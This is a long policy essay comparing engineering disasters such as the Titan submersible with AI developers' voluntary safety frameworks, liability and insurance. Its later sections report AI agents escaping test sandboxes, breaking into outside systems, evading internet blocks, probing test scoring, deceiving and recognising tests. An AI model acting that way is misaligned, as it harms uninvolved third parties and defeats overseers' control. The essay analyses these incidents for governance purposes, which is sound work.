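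ASME's standard had a procedure for approving new materials. Among other tests, the builder had to put a full-size hull through repeated cycles of pressure in front of an independent witness. The number of dives allowed was 1,000 fewer than half the number of cycles. Permission for 100 dives would have required 2,200 cycles, an enormous expense for a company short of money. OceanGate never applied to ABS. Its final hull made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took paying passengers to the *Titanic*.

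In 2019 OceanGate published an article explaining why *Titan* had no certificate. It argued that most accidents come from operators' mistakes, which certification does not prevent, and that explaining every innovation to outsiders would slow the company down. The point about operators is reasonable, but OceanGate did not run its dives carefully. Only four pages of its 155-page safety manual dealt with diving. Rush once had the 3,500-pound front dome fastened with 4 bolts instead of 18 to save time, and it fell off as the crew lifted *Titan* onto the ship.

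In January 2018 OceanGate's director of operations reported serious faults in the first hull, and Rush fired him. The director complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which did not investigate in time. The Coast Guard now calls this a missed opportunity. Members of the Marine Technology Society, the industry's professional body, drafted a letter warning of a possible catastrophe, but the society decided that sending it would break its own rules. Rush saw a draft and telephoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to say that he was leaving. The chairman replied that Rush had never paid to join.

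In 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking during a test dive, and OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that year's *Titanic* trips. A crack then appeared in the hull. OceanGate fired the director of engineering and built a second hull. In July 2022 passengers in the new hull heard a loud bang near the end of a dive. *Titan*'s sensors recorded a change in the hull that should have ended its use, but the company kept diving. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed on about its 39th dive, killing Rush and four others.

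Rush avoided the law as well as the standards. American rules cover any submersible with a paying passenger, so OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and dived in international waters. It dropped a plan to register *Titan* in the Bahamas after learning that the Bahamas required certification. The craft was not registered anywhere. Canadian officials knew it sailed from Newfoundland but not that it was unregistered, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. The board wants the voluntary international guidelines for passenger submersibles to become binding.

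The Coast Guard concluded that the Titan disaster was preventable and that OceanGate's poor engineering and its habit of punishing critics were among the main causes. It also admitted that its own guidance dated from 1993 and that it lacked expertise in submersibles. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) went further, finding that existing regulations and voluntary guidance had "enabled" OceanGate to operate unsafely, according to The Maritime Executive.

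Rush piloted *Titan* himself, so his own survival gave him an incentive to keep it safe. But he did not expect an accident, like the boiler owner who is sure his boiler cannot explode. Only someone with the power to stop the dives could have protected his passengers.

### What the disasters had in common

Each project had somebody whose job was to approve the work, but that person either depended on the builder or answered to nobody.

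| Disaster | Who checked the work | Weakness of the check | Where warnings stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Bridge | Theodore Cooper | Nobody reviewed his judgment | With Phoenix's managers, and with Cooper until the last day |
| 737 MAX | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing employed them | Inside Boeing |
| Grenfell Tower | Certifiers and council inspectors | Manufacturers paid the certifiers and hid test results | With manufacturers and government officials |
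| *Titan* | OceanGate's own staff | Rush could fire them | With Rush |

The builders also used something new, or something old in a new way, without testing it properly under the conditions it would face. Stopping to test it would have taken money or time. Cooper had no tests of compression members as large as those in his bridge. Boeing counted on pilots reacting faster than its own test pilot had. Arconic's certificate did not reflect how its panels burned in the shape used at Grenfell, and OceanGate tested its second hull at sea only in shallow water.

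Engineers or inspectors usually noticed the danger, so a lack of professional conscience does not explain most of these failures. McLure and OceanGate's two directors did roughly what NSPE's code requires, but none of them could stop the work. LeMessurier could do more because he ran his own firm and his client was willing to pay for the repair. Professional duty seems to work best when the engineer who finds a fault has the authority to act on it, or can quickly reach someone independent who does.

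Two of the four disasters happened inside regulated systems. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, and the council could have rejected Grenfell's cladding. A regulator was not enough when it relied on information that the builder controlled. But inquiries examine only failures, so they cannot show how often delegation works. Between February 2009 and January 2025, American airlines had no crash that killed more than one passenger, and many of the aircraft they flew had been certified with the help of manufacturers' employees.

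Inquiries can also make warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects have a fatal flaw, and engineers object to 9 of those and to 100 of the sound ones. Inquiries would find an ignored warning behind nine out of ten disasters, but 100 of the 109 objections would have been mistaken. A company that cancelled every project its engineers objected to would abandon many sound ones. It could instead have an independent engineer look into each objection. At Quebec, that would have meant checking one inspector's measurements and recalculating the weight of the bridge.

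## How AI developers have kept their own safety promises

The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX worked for the manufacturer, but their authority came from a federal agency. Employees who check a new AI model usually answer only to the company. The company decides how the model should behave, trains it to behave that way, writes most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders often do some testing too, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can strongly influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and what the public learns from them.

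Anthropic's safety framework depends heavily on the company's own judgement. It required a written case about the risks of misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was a cautious choice, but the company did not need anyone outside it to agree.

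A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its argument on eight main claims, including that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own model. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it would be unreliable if the model were misaligned.

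### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. The framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly discloses the change.

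The company also decides what its own rules mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model with High cyber capability without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and it judged that this model could not. OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour.

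Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. The company defines "critical capability levels" and tests models for early signs of reaching them. A model that reaches one needs a safety case review before release. The 2025 version extended these reviews to some uses inside the company and added the risk that a model might resist human attempts to correct it or shut it down. Google acknowledges that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

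Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed most often. By July 2026 it had gone through nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Anthropic (2026) still describes the current version, 3.4, as "voluntary".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks voluntary rules can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. But a company can copy a competitor's framework document much more easily than it can copy the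 precautions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments: if a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most important consequence, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards.

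Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had some effect. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. The company also turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was not certain that its models had passed the threshold requiring them. Earlier that month, however, it had narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded theft by sophisticated insiders more generally.

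Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a further statement, quoted by Firstpost, the company mentioned "heightened competition".

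The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces hard commitments with a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. The company also promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In February, the policy did not yet require that review for Anthropic's models. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers.

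Anthropic's new policy keeps a limited commitment to slowing down. According to Time, it promises a delay if the company's own leaders judge both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Supporters and critics disagree about what Anthropic originally promised. The employee who led the policy's rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong said that Anthropic could have called the promise conditional from the start, and that employees had not described it that way. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible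 Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

The critics have the stronger case about what outsiders could reasonably expect. Most readers would have understood the 2023 text to bind Anthropic whatever its competitors did, and a right to revise the policy is different from a condition that competitors follow it too. But Anthropic announced the change and made it before the strictest requirements applied, which is better than quietly ignoring them. Economic theory predicts roughly this outcome for a voluntary scheme without penalties.

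Version 1.0 of the policy left its strictest levels to be defined later. Anthropic promised in it to define the tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. By February 2026 such models had been in use for nine months, and Anthropic still described ASL-4 and above as "largely undefined".

### Scoring the promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety pledges to the White House, and the number later rose to 16. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored each company against a detailed rubric, using only what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was just over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11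 of the 16 scoring zero.

The study measured whether the public could verify the pledges, and it mostly could not verify those on securing model weights. A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its models, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 eventually published one. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored these 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any framework set a numerical limit for acceptable risk or clear conditions for stopping development.

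These low scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies kept them. The standards are also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices SaferAI looked for. But vague promises are easier to keep, and Responsible Care's pollution code had the same weakness.

Specific promises are easier to check. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to that share. Both of its leaders resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety information about the model. Google said it had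 honoured its commitments.

Anthropic has reviewed its own compliance, and most of the failures it reported were small. In the first year of its policy, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Another set was not designed to leave the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these failures had created more than minimal risk. Part of its response to the late tests was to extend the permitted interval from three months to six. Only a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline this way, though the change may have been sensible, because rushed tests can be poor ones.

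Anthropic's new roadmap is more specific. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside hackers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early. Although the company set the goal itself, the comparison with outside hackers makes it a real test.

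### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a closed security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

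Other incidents came to light over the following months. Most involved two different failures, one by the model and one by the company.

| Incident | What the models did | Where the company fell short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | An agent breached an Australian government health data portal | The government did not hear about it until September |
| OpenAI, July | Agents left a closed test and attacked Hugging Face | The isolation was too weak |
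| Anthropic, disclosed in July and August | Models entered outside companies' systems during security tests | Faulty test set-ups gave the models internet access |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training got around an internet block | The block had a gap |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October | Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies | It took months to find and report some cases |

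A model that works around a restriction is a failure of alignment, and nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that the model in the September incident escaped even though its training already penalised this kind of escape. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for lacking a solution that nobody has found yet.

The company is responsible for the precautions around the model, and some of the missing precautions were familiar. After the July break-in, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Monitoring takes substantial computing power, roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored activity uses. But OpenAI already had such a system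 and knew what it was for, so its position was comparable, in terms of the tugboat case, to that of an owner who had fitted radios to only part of the fleet.

OpenAI's controls worked better in September. Its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the review team received it three minutes later. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed and that the company had trouble shutting the model down. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that frontier training ran without live internet access and that a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds. These are improvements, but keeping a dangerous experiment off the internet was not a new idea, and OpenAI did it only after the second escape.

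The Australian case was a failure of governance whatever the reason for the delay. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it should have told the government much sooner, and if it didn't know, its monitoring was poor. The Australian magazine Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that in most of the later cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One American police department did not learn for two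 months that a tip it had received was false and came from Claude.

### Who had to tell

Much of this evidence comes from the developers themselves. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law mostly defines these as incidents involving deaths, injuries or a serious increase in catastrophic risk, and the reports are not public. Anthropic therefore probably searched its old test runs voluntarily, and OpenAI probably volunteered much of the detail in its accounts.

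Some other disclosures are now compulsory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. The older Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law, and it may define catastrophic risk differently. Not every published safety document is therefore evidence of self-regulation, and the voluntary parts are the easiest for the company to withdraw.

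Relying on voluntary disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. Axios wrote in August 2026 that every major AI company had reported recent cyber incidents (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). A company that searches 141,000 runs will probably find more incidents than one that doesn't search, so a short list may reflect either good control or poor monitoring.

### Pauses and a shelved model

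OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is some of the best evidence that a developer can restrain itself, because the company acted on a result that hurt its business, from tests it had designed. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more prone to deception and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

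The commercial sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders cannot tell from one case how many models with weaker warning signs the company has released.

Both companies also interrupted training:

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
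| Anthropic, by early September | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

In August OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Another time, it stopped its own staff from using a new model after incidents in which a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It rebuilt the monitoring to look at the whole sequence of steps.

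Most of these pauses followed an incident, as *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) show. But Anthropic said that no incident or credible threat of one had prompted its six-week delay, and that it wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would give up half of a three-month lead.

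Anthropic did all this after removing its promise to pause, and in April it had added a sentence to the policy confirming that it was still free to pause. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models. The written commitment may therefore have mattered less than the incidents, public pressure and the convictions of the people in charge, which can change without anyone publishing a new version of the policy.

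Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to stop developing AI altogether. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that competitors would share, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan, so slower development may have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

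OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra, the company's first Critical model, was on the market by 11 September. OpenAI had added safeguards, as its framework required, but it was still working on a broader approach on 28 September. It therefore released Astra under rules that it already considered incomplete.

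By November, OpenAI had introduced a new approach that relies on safety cases. It required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release. This is better than judging a model only when it is ready to sell, because the July and September incidents happened before release. It is not yet clear whether the reviews will stop a project that the company badly wants.

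### The people who left

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

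Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because he had seen how the company turned its test results into public reports. Still, people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, and safety-minded colleagues who stayed may have thought they could do more good inside. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagreed and urged them in October to leave. If many did, the companies might lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous release.

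Anthropic widened its channels for reporting breaches of its policy in February 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Such channels help only if staff trust them, and no AI developer appears to have published a survey of the people who test its models like the one Boeing carried out among its authorised representatives.

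## Which conditions for successful self-regulation hold for AI

The pauses of 2026 depended on the judgement of a few executives. In earlier industries, self-regulation lasted longer when something outside the firm also rewarded care, such as a test that exposed bad work or an insurer that checked for it. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has some of these supports, but most are weak.

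### Testing for alignment

An inspector could get definite evidence of whether a boiler would hold by pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. No accepted test shows that an AI model is aligned. Unlike a boiler, a model may also recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, give two reasons why AI is harder to test than an engine. An engine works by steps that its designer planned and understands, but people want AI systems partly because these systems can solve problems that people can't, so the designer may be unable to check the result. Customers also use the same model for a huge range of purposes, many of which the designer never considered.

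Ordinary testing reveals little about rare behaviour. If a developer runs a model through 10,000 realistic tasks and sees nothing dangerous, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the model acts dangerously in fewer than about 1 in 3,300 tasks. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could still do something dangerous up to about 300 times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

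Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it, whereas a boiler inspection was usually good for about a year.

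Auditors can already check more ordinary things, such as whether a test environment has a route to the internet and whether anybody responds to alarms. Several precautions of this kind failed in 2026, so inspection could help before anyone knows how to measure alignment.

### Lawsuits and the ability to pay

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of having "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

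The state is suing under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders and civil penalties, not damages for victims. It argues in part that OpenAI misled people by promising safeguards that it did not apply. If a court agrees, the state will be able to punish a company for breaking a voluntary safety promise. That would strengthen the promises companies have published, but it would also give their lawyers a reason to keep future ones vague.

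*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force through negligence law. American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, and in the tugboat case the court required more than common practice. A developer that ignored a published standard for isolating dangerous tests might therefore lose a lawsuit even if all its competitors had ignored it too. But a victim would still have to show that following the standard would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain why a model acted as it did.

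Private lawsuits have mostly concerned more familiar harms. A Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary invented a state lawsuit against the company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. OpenAI faces a copyright claim from the New York Times and a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that American lawsuits related to generative AI increased more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. That figure comes from Testudo, which sells AI insurance.

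In these cases the victims knew whom to blame. When an AI agent breaks into a computer network, the victims may not know that anything has happened. Two of the companies whose networks Anthropic's models entered were unaware of it. In Shavell's terms, a lawsuit is then unlikely, so the developer has little incentive to take care.

Leading developers can pay for harms of moderate size. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much as COVID-19 or more, and he cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion (Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). The $81 billion is about half of 1 per cent of that, so even a very rich developer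 could not pay the damages for the worst outcomes.

Weil suggests that courts could partly correct this by awarding punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a reckless practice leads to 1,000 near misses for every $16 trillion catastrophe. Damages of $16 billion per near miss would then make the developer bear the full expected cost, and Anthropic could have paid that sum five times from its share sale. If there were 100 near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be $160 billion, more than the share sale raised. Nobody knows which ratio is more accurate. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) adds that legislators or courts would first have to define a near miss, and that AI would change faster than the definition.

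### Insurers are withdrawing

Most current business insurance policies predate the widespread use of generative AI and generally cover it, but many insurers now want to stop covering it. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests, according to a press report that CSIS cites. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) told insurance brokers that exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients hadn't checked.

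A few specialist insurers offer a bargain like the one the factory mutuals offered. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask clients how they manage their AI. But CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per client.

AI developers themselves also have little insurance compared with what they could owe. OpenAI's coverage reportedly stops at about $300 million. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

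Boilers exploded one at a time, so an insurer covering thousands of them could predict its yearly losses fairly well. Thousands of companies now depend on the same few AI models, and a fault in one model could harm many of them on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. If one fault led to full claims on 1,000 policies of $25 million each, insurers would owe $25 billion.

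Insurers are therefore unlikely to do for AI what they did for New England's mills unless a government intervenes. Trout proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophe with one specialised company, ideally a mutual they own together. The law would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout's employer could gain from such a mandate, though it did not fund the research.

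If AI developers shared a single mutual insurer, they could not shop for a lenient one, and they would have a reason to watch each other because they would share the losses. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can regulate AI well, given the record of cyber insurance. But a mutual with perhaps five clients could afford to keep engineers inside each company, an advantage cyber insurers lacked. It would still have little more money than the developers that own it, so it could do little to cover a catastrophe too large for them to pay for.

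Weil accepts this limit and would require cover only for harms that private insurers can pay for. Premiums would then reflect those harms but not the most extreme risks, so Weil would also make insurers publish their risk assessments and pay for false ones. If one developer's accident cost more than the insurable amount, all developers could share the excess, as nuclear operators do, and the government could pay above a further limit. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop. However, a developer has less reason to prevent a catastrophe if it expects taxpayers to pay for it.

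### Reputation and the firms outside

Anthropic's share prospectus listed "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" among the risks to its business, even if its own models were not responsible (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Nuclear utilities had the same fear after Three Mile Island. The small number of AI firms is also favourable. Thomas estimates that an industry body would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with about 160 in Responsible Care.

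AI developers already have such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on managing risk. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it. But membership is voluntary, the Forum has no legal authority over its members, and no government agency supervises it. In these respects it is more like the early Responsible Care than INPO.

Competition makes cooperation harder. Nuclear utilities served separate regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Thomas argues that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. Anthropic told its own investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether companies competing for market share should police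 themselves at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would benefit the leading company, so competitors may distrust the proposal even if it is right.

Customers reward some kinds of safety. A company will lose business if its agent deletes users' files, but it may not if the agent breaks into a stranger's computer to finish a user's task. The serious incidents of 2026 mostly harmed people other than the agent's user.

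Developers that publish their model weights for anyone to download are the hardest to bring into a voluntary scheme. Some of the most important are Chinese companies outside the American industry's institutions. Even a developer that joined could not withdraw a model once people had copied it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. If such a model caused a disaster, the public might lose trust in every developer, including those that had followed the rules. One safety advantage of downloadable models is that outsiders can examine them without the developer's permission.

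### State laws and the threat of stricter ones

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers. The legal website Lawfare notes that both laws apply mainly to companies with annual revenue of around $500 million or more. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026, explains that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

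These laws let developers write most of their own frameworks. The boiler laws went further and specified details such as the test pressure and the type of joint. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company that has just raised $81 billion. The Illinois audits may matter more if the auditors examine more than management systems, which were all that Responsible Care's auditors checked.

The threat of stricter laws probably influences developers more than the existing fines. In July 2026 members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Anthropic supported the three state laws, but its chief executive now considers them inadequate. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants an agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the FAA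 can with aircraft. In November he also proposed placing independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies.

The threat of regulation is not constant, however. A federal executive order seeks to override some state AI laws, and SB 813, a California bill to license private verifiers, failed this year. If Maxwell and his colleagues' theory is right, developers will regulate themselves about enough to prevent a law, and may do less once a law seems unlikely to pass.

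### Who should check the developers?

Most proposals combine private expertise with some public power, but they differ over who chooses the checker.

| Proposal | Who checks the developers | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory bodies with federal support | Industry bodies | Rewards compliance, for example when it buys AI |
| A supervised body like the one for stockbrokers | One industry body | Makes membership compulsory and can overrule the body |
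| Licensed private regulators | A private regulator that the developer hires | Sets the required results and grants licences |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, or experts they hire | Sets the minimum cover |
| Third-party audits | Independent auditors | May require audits and approve their standards |
| A body modelled on INPO | Staff and visiting engineers from other developers | Keeps its own inspectors and the power to stop a project |

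In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) expects industry bodies to do much of the regulating of AI in the near future, because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. These bodies could write enforceable rules, audit their members and punish violations by withdrawing certification or access to markets. Gavoor regards competition law as the main obstacle, since rivals that agree to exclude another firm may be breaking it. This approach could start soonest, but a developer that disliked a penalty could leave, and federal contracts would keep it in only if it valued them more than its independence.

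Thomas would solve that problem by making membership compulsory. Every American brokerage firm has to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine a firm or ban it from the business. A federal agency approves the Authority's rules and can change them. For AI, Thomas proposes that Congress create a new agency and that the Frontier Model Forum become the industry body, with a board made up of independent directors and one director from each member. Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, though the agency could reverse them. A compulsory rule would apply to every developer, so none would lose customers by following it.

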